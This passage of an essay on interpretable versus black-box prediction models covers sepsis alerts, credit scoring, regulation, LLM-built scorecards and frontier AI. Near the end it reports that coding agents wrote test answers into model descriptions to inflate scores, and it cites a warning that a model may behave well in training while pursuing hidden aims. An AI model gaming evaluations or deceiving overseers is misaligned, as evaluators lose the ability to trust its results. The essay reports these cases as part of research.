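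Part of the gap came from what each side counted as sepsis. One of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic told MedCity News (2021) that the study ignored the tuning a hospital has to do before using the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

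This well-known black box was a logistic regression, so it was opaque mainly because it was secret. One of its inputs was antibiotic treatment, which doctors often start because they already suspect an infection. Anyone who could read the model might have noticed that some of its warnings would come too late to help.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses boosted trees and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For the last row of this table, they set each alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

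| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Boosted trees, tuned locally |
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AUC in the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The more complex model did better at every site, but it's unclear how much this counts against Rudin, because the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the trees. Epic also corrected problems in the first version's design, and all four systems had tuned the new version to their own records. Nobody gave a logistic regression the same improvements.

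The second version still produces many false alarms. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using this version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### How a vendor's model reaches hospitals

Epic says it doesn't charge for its sepsis model, so fees for predictions can't explain why the model spread. The news site STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Epic replied that the payment programme was voluntary, and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model or one of their own.

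Convenience probably matters more than payments. ONC, the American government's office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models with their records software in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% had models from the company that supplied the software, and 50% had built some themselves. Many hospitals may decide only whether to switch on the model that came with their software, without ever choosing between a simple model and a complex one.

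Many hospitals also don't know how well their predictive models work for their patients. In a survey by Paige Nong and colleagues, reported by Healthcare Dive, only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own data. ONC's figure for 2024 is 82%, but this includes hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. A hospital that hasn't tested its black box can't know whether a scorecard would match it.

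Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip testing AI for accuracy and bias for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill, and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. These are the researchers' own suggestions, and they concern testing rather than the choice of model, so there is little direct evidence of why buyers prefer black boxes.

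### Training and procurement

Rudin blames researchers' training for part of the problem. They learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, and many organisations employ nobody who could build an interpretable model. This shortage matters less than it did in 2019, because free software can now fit an explainable boosting machine (EBM) in minutes. But people who know the subject still have to choose meaningful features, and an organisation may prefer a method that needs less of their time.

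Buyers who choose the model with the highest advertised accuracy may be choosing the one with the most favourable test. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. That range of 0.09 is almost twice the average gap between logistic regression and the best foundation model on the 14 loan portfolios.

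The unit of measurement also affects how accurate a model appears. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 when they scored each visit once, but 0.76 when they scored every prediction during the stay. A hospital that built a good scorecard and scored every prediction could wrongly conclude that a vendor's product, scored once per visit, was better.

A manager may also feel safer buying what other hospitals use. If a popular product fails, the manager can point to the vendor and hundreds of other customers, whereas the hospital alone would be responsible for a failed in-house scorecard. This motive is plausible, but neither hospital survey measured it.

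### When secrecy or complexity is worth having

People can game a model they can read. The applicant with the loan card could avoid the 2 points for a recent inquiry by waiting a month to apply, without becoming any more able to repay.

Rudin argues that a credit score people can game is badly designed, and that improving the score should require becoming more creditworthy. This is a good standard, but few scores meet it, because many useful features only correlate with the outcome. The standard is even harder to meet in fraud detection, where criminals will change whatever gives them away. The risk of gaming is a reason to keep a model secret, but it doesn't justify a complex one, because a lender can keep a five-line scorecard secret too. Explaining a black box also weakens its protection against gaming, since a counterfactual explanation shows applicants what to change.

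A large bank may maintain dozens of models. Baesens and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model could spare it from tuning and retraining each one. If the bank used the same method to predict defaults, losses and the amounts outstanding at default, its staff and regulators might also find the models easier to check. These benefits are expected rather than shown, because the benchmark measured accuracy and not maintenance costs.

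Small gains in accuracy can also be worth a lot of money to a large lender. Banks use default predictions to decide whom to accept and to set interest rates, provisions for losses and the capital they must hold. Such gains are a sound reason to use a black box that is more accurate than a well-built interpretable model.

### Black boxes that need no tuning

Rudin accepted in 2019 that interpretable models usually take more effort to build. The foundation models of 2026 have made black boxes even easier to build, because they need no tuning. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to a million rows and, once it has processed them, scores a new case in well under a second. An EBM is also quick to fit, but somebody then has to read its curves and investigate the strange ones, and a black box saves time partly because nobody can check it this way.

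The strongest of these models are complicated and secret. Prior Labs publishes the weights of TabPFN-3.5, but the licence forbids commercial use, including using the model's outputs in internal business decisions, so a lender must buy a separate licence to use it in production. The most accurate version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, is available only through Prior Labs' online interface or a commercial deployment, and the company withholds the details of how it works.

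On one benchmark, BeyondArena, the secret version leads the published model by only 20 Elo points, so it would be expected to win on about 53% of datasets. Foundation models still fit the business Rudin described, in which a company sells access to predictions that customers can't reproduce with pencil and paper. Unlike COMPAS, though, they often predict better than simple models.

### What the law requires

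Regulation B, the American rule that requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, doesn't prescribe a type of model, but it makes interpretable models more convenient. A lender using a scorecard can read the reasons directly from it, while a lender using boosted trees has to choose an explanation method and a comparison group.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but allows either an interpretable model or an explained black box. Developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. People who receive a significant adverse decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing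 the high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest.

European data-protection law gives people a similar right to an explanation. Rudin complained in 2019 that nobody knew whether the explanation had to be faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in the case of a customer refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company behind the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that giving the customer a complicated formula isn't enough. It added that telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company could therefore satisfy the law with a counterfactual explanation of a black box, but not by publishing every tree of a boosted model.

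American rules for hospital software are moving away from disclosure. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, since January 2025, certified records software has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert. These facts include the tool's intended use, training data, known risks and measured performance. The California Attorney General (2026) opposed the removal of this duty in a letter that compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

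The government removed the duty anyway in October 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The changes take effect between 27 December 2026 and 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). A hospital that wants to know how a vendor validated its model may then have to negotiate for the information.

### Rudin's two proposals

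Rudin would change these incentives by law. Her stricter proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, and selling one in such a case could count as false advertising. Her weaker proposal would let an organisation introduce a black box only if it reported how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

She expects the ban to rule out commercial recidivism models and possibly credit scores, but warns that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would benefit society. The reporting duty carries less of this risk, and it would have produced the comparison with a well-built interpretable model that is still missing for lending.

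Both proposals depend on someone searching hard for a good interpretable model. Under the ban, a company that found one would lose its product, so it would have a strong reason to search badly. Under the reporting duty, it could fit a single greedy tree with default settings and report the poor result. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to prevent this. But critics need the data to show that a better model exists, and hospitals and lenders can rarely publish their records.

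American employment law has a similar rule about discrimination. If a hiring test disproportionately screens out one group, the employer must show that the test is necessary for the job. Even then, a challenger can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. The challenger therefore has to find the alternative, although the employer has the data and staff to look for one.

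Such alternatives can go unnoticed unless someone searches for them, as researchers did with the Taiwanese credit records. A law like Rudin's ban would therefore work better if it required the organisation to search for them and record what it tried. A regulator could also let an independent team fit interpretable models to the same records, then test those models and the organisation's on cases that neither side has seen.

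### What counts as equally accurate

The law would also have to define equal performance. The sepsis results show that the definition must specify the outcome, the patients and the unit of measurement. Otherwise, each side could choose the test that favours its own model.

The rule would also need a margin. If two models counted as equal unless the difference between them was statistically significant, a scorecard whose AUC was 0.02 lower would usually pass with 1,000 test cases, but one that was only 0.002 lower would fail with a million. A better rule would set a margin in advance, such as the 0.01 that Baesens and colleagues treated as the smallest difference that matters in practice, and require evidence that the scorecard falls short by less than that.

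This evidence requires a lot of data. The standard error given earlier was about 0.02 for 1,000 borrowers. If the two models' AUCs have a correlation of 0.8 across samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 0.013. For a scorecard that is truly as good as the black box to have an 80% chance of passing at the 5% significance level, the standard error must fall to 0.01/2.49, or about 0.004, which requires roughly 10,000 borrowers. A credit union with 500 applications a year would need 20 years of records, and the early ones would be too old to be useful. A regulator could instead pool recent records from many small lenders and run the comparison once for all of them.

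## Using language models to build interpretable models

Building a good interpretable model requires subject experts, whose time is expensive. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, which gives it some of the same knowledge and the ability to write code. Researchers use language models to suggest features, write rules and read documents while they build a predictor. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) also uses them to describe and debug GAMs. The language model is a black box, but the finished predictor is supposed to be a short model that people can read.

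How interpretable the resulting model is depends on whether the language model must run on each new case. Some methods need the language model only during training, while others use it to process each new patient's notes, so people can inspect only the last step.

### Five questions about a hospital note

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days. Much of its information about them is in doctors' notes, which a scorecard can't use directly. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) ran a simulation with notes from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital records, and five yes-or-no questions. Three were whether the note mentions that the patient has ever drunk alcohol, smoked, or used recreational drugs, and two were whether it implies that the patient is unemployed or retired.

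A language model answers these questions for every past patient, which turns the notes into a table with five columns of ones and zeros. A program then fits a scorecard to the table and the known outcomes. For a new patient, the language model answers the questions again and the scorecard adds up the points. The notes, points and risks below are invented:

| Note | Alcohol (1 point) | Smoking (1) | Drugs (2) | Unemployed (1) | Retired (1) | Total | Risk |
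|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired driver. Stopped smoking in 2009. Does not drink. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 31% |
| Lost warehouse job in March. Smokes, drinks most evenings, uses cocaine. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 78% |
| Teacher. Never smoked. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

A patient with no points has odds of 1 to 9, and each point doubles the odds. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the language model's answers are harder to check. If the model counts a retired driver as unemployed, the first patient's total rises to 3 and the risk to 47%.

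The teacher's note doesn't mention alcohol or drugs, so "no" is the correct answer to both questions. But a doctor could easily read those zeros to mean that the teacher uses neither. If the teacher uses both, the total should be 3 and the risk 47%. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) warns about the same mistake in established clinical scores, where counting an unmentioned symptom as absent can put a patient in a lower-risk category. It recommends asking for a missing fact only when the answer could change the decision.

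The hospital could use this scorecard without a language model by having a nurse ask the five questions at discharge. It would have to refit the points first, because patients' answers may differ from what their notes record.

### Searching for the questions

In practice nobody knows the right questions in advance. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, had GPT-4 look for them. Their text bottleneck model is a concept bottleneck model for documents, and it grows one question at a time:

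1. The program finds training texts that the current questions can't tell apart. For example, two restaurant reviews both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one gives three stars and the other five.
2. GPT-4 reads these texts and proposes a question that would separate them, such as how varied the menu is.
3. GPT-4 answers the question for the training texts, and the program codes the answers as +1, −1 or 0.
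4. The program refits a linear model and keeps the question only if the predictions improve.

After 30 rounds, the result is a weighted sum of at most 30 answers. Ludan and colleagues compared it with language models that they had fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) or prompted with up to ten examples. These are average accuracies on nine of their twelve datasets:

| Method | Three sentiment datasets | Six others |
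|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Text bottleneck model | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| BERT (a much smaller language model), fine-tuned | 79.1% | 67.1% |
| Naive Bayes on word counts | 64.3% | 49.4% |

The bottleneck barely reduced accuracy when the task was to judge whether a text was favourable, because that judgement can be split into separate questions. It reduced accuracy far more on fake news, where the text bottleneck model was right 75.5% of the time and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was right 95.0% of the time. All these language models are now several generations old. Current ones would probably answer the questions better, but black boxes have improved too.

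BC-LLM, the method that Feng and colleagues introduced, can also replace questions it has already accepted. It first has a language model list key phrases in each note and suggest a starting set of questions. Then it repeats four steps:

1. Drop one question. In a random half of the patients, find the phrases that best predict what the remaining questions miss.
2. Show those phrases to the language model and ask for replacement questions.
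3. Have the language model answer the new questions for every patient.
4. Use the other half of the patients to decide between the old question and a new one.

In the simplest version, the program accepts a new question with probability

min{ 1, *p*(*y*<sub>B</sub> | *y*<sub>A</sub>, new) / *p*(*y*<sub>B</sub> | *y*<sub>A</sub>, old) }

where *y*<sub>A</sub> are the outcomes in the half that inspired the question and *y*<sub>B</sub> those in the other half. A question that makes the second set of outcomes twice as probable always gets in, and one that makes them half as probable gets in half the time. Bad suggestions therefore tend to drop out. The share of rounds in which a question survives also indicates how strongly the data support it. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search settles on the best set of questions as the data grow, even if the language model's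 suggestions are poor. In the simulation, 400 notes were enough to match a model that had received the true questions.

BC-LLM was also tested on a real hospital's model of readmission after heart failure, which used laboratory values and similar measurements. Adding four questions about the patients' notes raised the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.64. With only 500 test patients, the 95% confidence interval for the new AUC runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain may be much smaller or larger. Four clinicians rated the questions' relevance at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.1 or less for the other models' features. Some questions also covered things the hospital could act on, such as whether follow-up appointments were scheduled.

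The best comparison with features chosen by people is a test on bird photographs. BC-LLM identified the species correctly 68.0% of the time, against 65.8% for a model using 312 features defined and labelled by hand and 66.4% for an image network with only its last layer refitted. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the three are about equal, but BC-LLM did not need hand-labelled features.

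### What stays hidden when a language model answers

Both methods have to run a language model on every new text. A reader can see that "drug use" adds 2 points, but not why the language model found drug use in a particular note. People can check each answer against the text, which is an advantage over a plain risk score. Text bottleneck models make this easier by quoting the passage behind each answer.

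The answers are often wrong, though. In Ludan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's answers to questions about restaurant reviews matched those of human annotators 82% of the time on average. For news articles, they matched 57% of the time, partly because some questions required outside facts. If a language model gets each of five questions right 82% of the time, independently, it gets all five right for only 37% of patients.

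A scorecard can still predict well even when the language model's answers are wrong, because the program fits the points to those answers rather than to the truth. If the language model always counts retired people as unemployed, the fitted points will compensate, but the column will no longer match its heading. If the supplier then updates the language model and it starts classifying retired people differently, the points will be wrong although nobody has edited the scorecard. A hospital should therefore keep to one version of the model, run the same notes through it several times, and compare its answers with clinicians' answers for a sample of patients.

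The annotators also judged that 25% of the questions in text bottleneck models repeated earlier ones and 15% asked for the final answer. The hospital equivalent of the latter would be "Does this patient seem likely to return?" A one-line scorecard with that question could be accurate, but the language model would be making the whole prediction.

Other researchers have mostly tried to lower the cost of this approach. *ClinStructor* (2025) criticises text bottleneck models because they need many expensive rounds of training and were tested on only about 250 examples. It extracts all its features from a clinical note in one step. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) points out that text bottleneck models also need several GPT-4 queries for each text, and instead trains a layer of named concepts inside a smaller network. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) label the concepts with a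 small language model instead of a large one. These methods are cheaper, but they still use a neural network to read every text.

### Dropping the language model after training

*Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using the language model only to fit the predictor. The predictor, Aug-GAM, adds up one number, or weight, for each short phrase in a text. An ordinary model of this kind has trouble with rare phrases because it has too little data to estimate their weights. In one collection of financial news, 91% of three-word phrases appeared only once in the training data.

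Aug-GAM passes each phrase separately through BERT, which turns phrase *i* into a list of numbers *φ*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>). Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then fits a single set of weights *w* for all phrases, and the score of a text is

*β* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*·*φ*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Each product *w*·*φ*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is just a number, so the program can compute it once for every phrase, store the results in a dictionary and discard BERT. (Someone who wants a weight for a phrase that never appeared in training has to run BERT again.)

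Aug-Tree does something similar for decision trees. CART picks a phrase to split on, such as "not good". GPT-3 generates 100 similar phrases, and the program removes any that make the split worse. The finished tree checks whether a text contains any of the remaining phrases.

These are the test accuracies of Aug-GAM and its rivals:

| Dataset | Phrase counts alone | Aug-GAM | GPT-3, prompted | BERT, fine-tuned |
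|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0% | 92.8% | 39.6% | 98.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0% | 81.6% | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8% | 86.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| Emotion in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 45.1% | 93.6% |

Dropping the language model left Aug-GAM four to six percentage points behind fine-tuned BERT. Its dictionary is also too large for anyone to review in full for mistakes, because the financial news alone contains 39,597 different three-word phrases, though anyone can look up the few that occur in one sentence.

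A language model can also write code that extracts information from text, so that the model isn't needed when the code runs. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, used a small, cheap language model to write short Python functions that find a requested value, such as a laboratory result, in a clinical note. The functions found 91.4% of the values, and 96.1% of what they returned was correct. On a measure that combines the two, they scored 93.7, close to the 95.3 scored by patterns the researchers had written with a far stronger model. Such code always gives the same answer for the same note. It is better suited to finding numbers with recognisable names and units than to answering questions such as whether a note implies unemployment.

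### Features, rules and checklists for tables

Tables already have readable columns, so a language model helps mainly by combining them in ways an expert might. *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) introduced CAAFE, which gives GPT-4 a description of the dataset, the column names and ten sample rows. GPT-4 writes code for a new feature and a comment on why it should help. CAAFE then runs the code, refits the predictor and keeps the feature only if accuracy on held-out cases rises. CAAFE repeats this process ten times.

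CAAFE raised the average AUC on 14 datasets from 0.798 to 0.822, but about three-quarters of that gain came from a dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games, where the AUC rose from 0.699 to 0.954. GPT-4 had written a feature that counts completed lines, which decide who wins. The average gain on the other 13 datasets was about 0.006, and on German credit records it was 0.0008. The main results use TabPFN as the predictor, so people can read the new features but not the model that combines them. A lender could use the same features in a scorecard instead.

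AgentScore, which Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) describe in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, produces a complete bedside checklist in which every item is worth one point. A language model that never sees individual patients' records proposes rules, including ratios and changes over time. A program discards rules that predict poorly or largely duplicate others, and a second language model rejects any that make no clinical sense. A third assembles a short list, which the program tests on held-out patients. One checklist for people with cystic fibrosis flags a high risk of death at two points:

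| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Lung function at least 15% below the best of the past five years | 1 |
| Lung function 50% of the expected level or less | 1 |
| Lung function 30% of the expected level or less | 1 |
| Intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 at home | 1 |

A patient whose lung function is at 30% or less gets two points from the second and third items alone. The checklist therefore includes a simple cut-off that doctors already use and adds ways for other patients to qualify. AgentScore's checklists for British cystic fibrosis patients ranked Canadian patients by risk better than existing guidelines did.

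On eight hospital prediction tasks, the average AUC was 0.71 for AgentScore, 0.68 for FasterRisk, 0.66 for RiskSLIM, 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for a decision tree. When a language model wrote the checklist without checks against data, the average fell to 0.59. Eighteen clinicians, assuming both were equally accurate, preferred to use AgentScore's checklists over FasterRisk's cards in 81% of comparisons.

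CLIPPER, the rule learner that Kumar and colleagues built, works one rule at a time:

1. The program draws up to 100 training cases, favouring those that the current rules get wrong.
2. A language model reads them and writes one rule as a short piece of code.
3. The program tests the rule on all the training cases. If it helps, the rule gets a weight of about ½ log(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the shares of positive and negative cases it covers, counting difficult cases more heavily.
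4. The program updates the importance of each case and starts again.

A rule that covers 20% of the positive weight and 5% of the negative weight gets a weight of ½ log 4, or 0.69. To score a case, the program starts with a constant and adds the weight of each rule that applies. Scoring does not use a language model. The typical model has about 5 to 14 rules.

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, a 1999 program that builds rules in the same loop by searching the data. On seven tables, including the COMPAS and FICO records, CLIPPER's average error with 100 training cases was 24.8% and SLIPPER's was 26.2%. With 2,000 cases, SLIPPER had the lower error, 21.3% against 22.2%. Background knowledge apparently helps most when data are scarce. When the researchers also showed the language model the best single condition SLIPPER had found for each feature, CLIPPER did better at eight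 of nine training sizes.

A lender may not need special software for this. With 250 training cases, the strongest general-purpose coding agents reached error rates of about 23%, slightly below CLIPPER's, though they cost more per run. Some agents tried to download existing rule-learning programs instead of writing rules themselves, which spoiled the experiment but might be acceptable to a lender.

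### Trees from column names, and memorised datasets

A language model can write a decision tree without seeing any data. Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2024), in *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, told four language models what to predict and the names and units of the features, and showed them an example tree. The resulting trees, limited to two levels, beat trees fitted to the data on four of 15 small datasets. Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, instead follow CART's steps but use a language model to supply the probabilities that CART would compute from data. Such trees could be useful for a rare disease or a new loan product with no past cases.

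These results may be too favourable, because 13 of the 15 datasets were public. Knauer and colleagues found signs that at least one of the language models had information about 54% of the public datasets and had partly memorised 62%. A model trained on a dataset, or on articles analysing it, may repeat a published result when it appears to be reasoning from the column names. The researchers added two private datasets on recovery from injuries for this reason, but two are too few to show whether memorisation inflated the results.

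Kumar and colleagues checked for memorisation by replacing all the names in their tables with meaningless labels, and CLIPPER's error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The names therefore helped, but hiding them removes legitimate knowledge along with memorised answers, so this test can't separate the two. Testing on data newer than the language model's training can. On a collection of texts whose labels appeared after that training had ended, CLIPPER's error was 6.9% and SLIPPER's was 8.4%. CAAFE was also tested on four datasets newer than GPT-4's training data, where it raised AUC by only about 0.004 on average.

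Memorisation mainly distorts published comparisons. A hospital that tests a finished checklist on its own private records gets an unbiased estimate of how well it performs, however the language model came up with the rules.

### Imported biases

Screening proposed rules against private records doesn't remove bias. A language model may suggest a rule because its training text repeats a stereotype, and the rule may pass the screening because past decisions reflected the same stereotype. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that AgentScore doesn't enforce fairness between groups and may learn biases in clinical practice or record-keeping. A reviewer can still remove an objectionable item because the checklist is short. When a language model writes a decision tree without data, a reviewer is the only safeguard against such a rule.

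Bias in the answers is harder to see. Suppose a language model is more likely to infer drug use from an ambiguous note when the patient is young and poor. The scorecard still adds the same 2 points for every patient recorded as using drugs, so it looks fair. The hospital could test for this bias by changing the patient's age or address in a set of notes and counting how often the model's answers change.

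A language model can also leave out useful rules. It proposes patterns that make sense given what people have already written, so a real but unexpected pattern may never be tested against the data.

### Agents that design new kinds of model

The most recent work uses coding agents to invent new types of interpretable model. *automodel* (Virgolin, Desmond et al., 2026) gives commercial agents reusable instructions for model discovery and reports new models in fields from astrophysics to tyre dynamics. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan et al., 2026) has agents repeatedly rewrite the code of a regression model, and scores each version on its accuracy across 65 datasets and on how well GPT-4o can answer questions about the fitted model from its printed description. A typical question is what the model would predict for given inputs.

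The agents produced 467 models. One of them, HingeEBM, came close to TabPFN's average accuracy ranking, and GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 17% for TabPFN and 69% for ordinary linear regression. Some other models scored well because the agents had written answers to the test questions into the printed descriptions. Singh and colleagues discovered this when those models did much worse on new questions.

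No person took the reading test, so it isn't known whether a doctor or loan officer would understand these models. Of the ten models the researchers examined closely, eight pair a predictor with a separately designed description. HingeEBM, for instance, prints one straight-line slope per feature but predicts with more complicated curves. The printed equation only approximates the model and carries the same risk of unfaithfulness as any other post-hoc explanation.

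## Whether the argument applies to frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and most are very large language models. Rudin's argument applies in full when a bank considers letting one decide on loans. It has little force against using one to write software, because no interpretable model does that equally well. Researchers are still finding out how far the argument applies to the design of large models, where the question is whether engineers could build one that people can follow.

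### Scoring patients and borrowers with a language model

A hospital can describe a patient in a prompt and ask a language model how likely the patient is to die. The outcome is no easier to predict than before, and the hospital could still fit a scorecard to its records. Under Rudin's burden of proof, the hospital would have to show that the language model predicts better than the scorecard.

When plenty of past cases are available, language models have mostly performed worse than conventional methods. *REACT-LLM* (2025) compared 15 language models with conventional methods on seven clinical prediction tasks, using three measures. Conventional methods such as XGBoost, random forests and logistic regression had the best scores except on one measure for one task, where Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.854 and a random forest 0.847. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) cites two earlier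 medical comparisons in which conventional methods also performed better.

Those language models are now old, but newer ones have had similar trouble. *VRLLM* (2026) describes a test of frontier models on 10,000 transactions from a company's own data. The company's main measure is how many of the relevant transactions a model catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms, and every model scored zero on it. The models were improving from one generation to the next, but the paper concludes that a model still needs training on the task's own records to produce sufficiently fine-grained scores.

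Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of past cases and new rows in a single prompt, with no tools, to find the cause. On average across 11 small tables, the model closed only 42% of the accuracy gap between always guessing the most common answer and using the best conventional method. It could find and copy a column containing the answer among 60 others, so the table's layout was not the problem. Rounding the numbers made no difference.

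Claude's accuracy did depend on the number of columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki took artificial data with two features and rewrote them as up to 64 columns, each a different mixture of the original two. The extra columns added no information, but Claude's accuracy fell rapidly as their number grew, while conventional methods did as well as before or better.

This experiment leaves out two strengths of a frontier model. Mixed columns have no meaningful names, so background knowledge can't help. And a model with tools could write a few lines of code and fit a logistic regression. The fitted regression would then score the patients, and the hospital could insist on one that its doctors can read. (Garnelo's employer, Fundamental Technologies, also builds tabular models of its own, so it has an interest in the result.)

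### Decisions with few past cases

Background knowledge helps most when an organisation has few past cases or none. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a language model that returns the probability that the answer to a question is yes. Ordinary code first checks each customer for warning signs, such as a recent missed payment. Jev then reads the results along with the customer's job, income and history. It estimates the probability that the occupation is high-risk and the probability that the customer is high-risk. The score is the product of the two.

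Without any labelled cases, Jev ranked customers about as well as, or better than, boosted trees, logistic regression and TabPFN trained on about a thousand labelled cases. It is also cheap, at about $31 for 546,018 loans from the American lender Lending Club. But a logistic regression trained on all 262,992 earlier Lending Club loans had an AUC of 0.681, compared with roughly 0.65 for Jev. A lender with years of records would therefore lose accuracy by switching to Jev, while a lender with a new product might gain accuracy.

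*TabXLLM* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a language model trained specially on tables. On 21 tasks with numerical outcomes, the model's average error without any labelled cases was 0.161, compared with 0.174 for XGBoost trained on 32 cases per task.

Among the methods that Yang and colleagues tested without labelled cases, the only readable alternative to Jev was a count of the warning signs. On artificial money-laundering data, the count had an AUC of 0.830 and Jev had 0.923. Context explains some of the gap, since the same warning sign can apply to a teacher who receives one small payment from abroad and to an unemployed customer who sends out five times more money than comes in. But the count also treats every sign as equally serious and ignores occupation. A scorecard with sensible weights would have been a fairer comparison, and a language model could draft one without any past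 cases.

Staff who use Jev can see the warning signs but not how Jev weighs them against someone's job. To find out whether it marks down cleaners or taxi drivers unfairly, a lender would have to submit applications that differ only in occupation and compare the results.

These comparisons don't cover hiring. Employers mostly start from CVs, which are text, so the closest interpretable alternative is a scorecard with questions that a language model answers for each CV.

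### Writing code and proving theorems

No scorecard can write a program or prove a theorem, and Rudin doesn't claim that one can. She counts language among the non-noisy problems, where complex networks dominate. An organisation that uses a frontier model for such work easily meets her burden of proof, because there is no interpretable model to compare it with.

Noise doesn't quite separate the problems simple models handle well from those they don't, though. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the next word of a text is partly a matter of chance. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, estimated how well ordinary language models would do with unlimited size and data. Their best estimate is an average loss of 1.86, equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens (*e*<sup>1.86</sup>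 ≈ 6.4). Next-word prediction is therefore noisy by Rudin's definition, yet small models are far worse at it than large ones, probably because the link between a text and its next word is too complicated for a simple model to approximate.

This exception covers much of what people value in frontier models, but not every use of them. A model's skill at mathematics is no evidence that a court needs it to predict rearrest, and the court would still have to compare the model with a rule list.

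People can also check some of this work without understanding how the model produced it. A proof checker can verify a proof, and a programmer can test a program. An AI agent that acts on its own for hours is harder to check, because nobody can test every situation in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that safety methods based on behaviour may fail against a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. That is a reason to want a model whose workings people can inspect, but the model would have to be large.

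### Transformers with most of their weights removed

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step transforms the numbers at each position. Almost every number affects many others, so a person can't trace how the model reached its output.

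In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and removed most of the connections between their neurons. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

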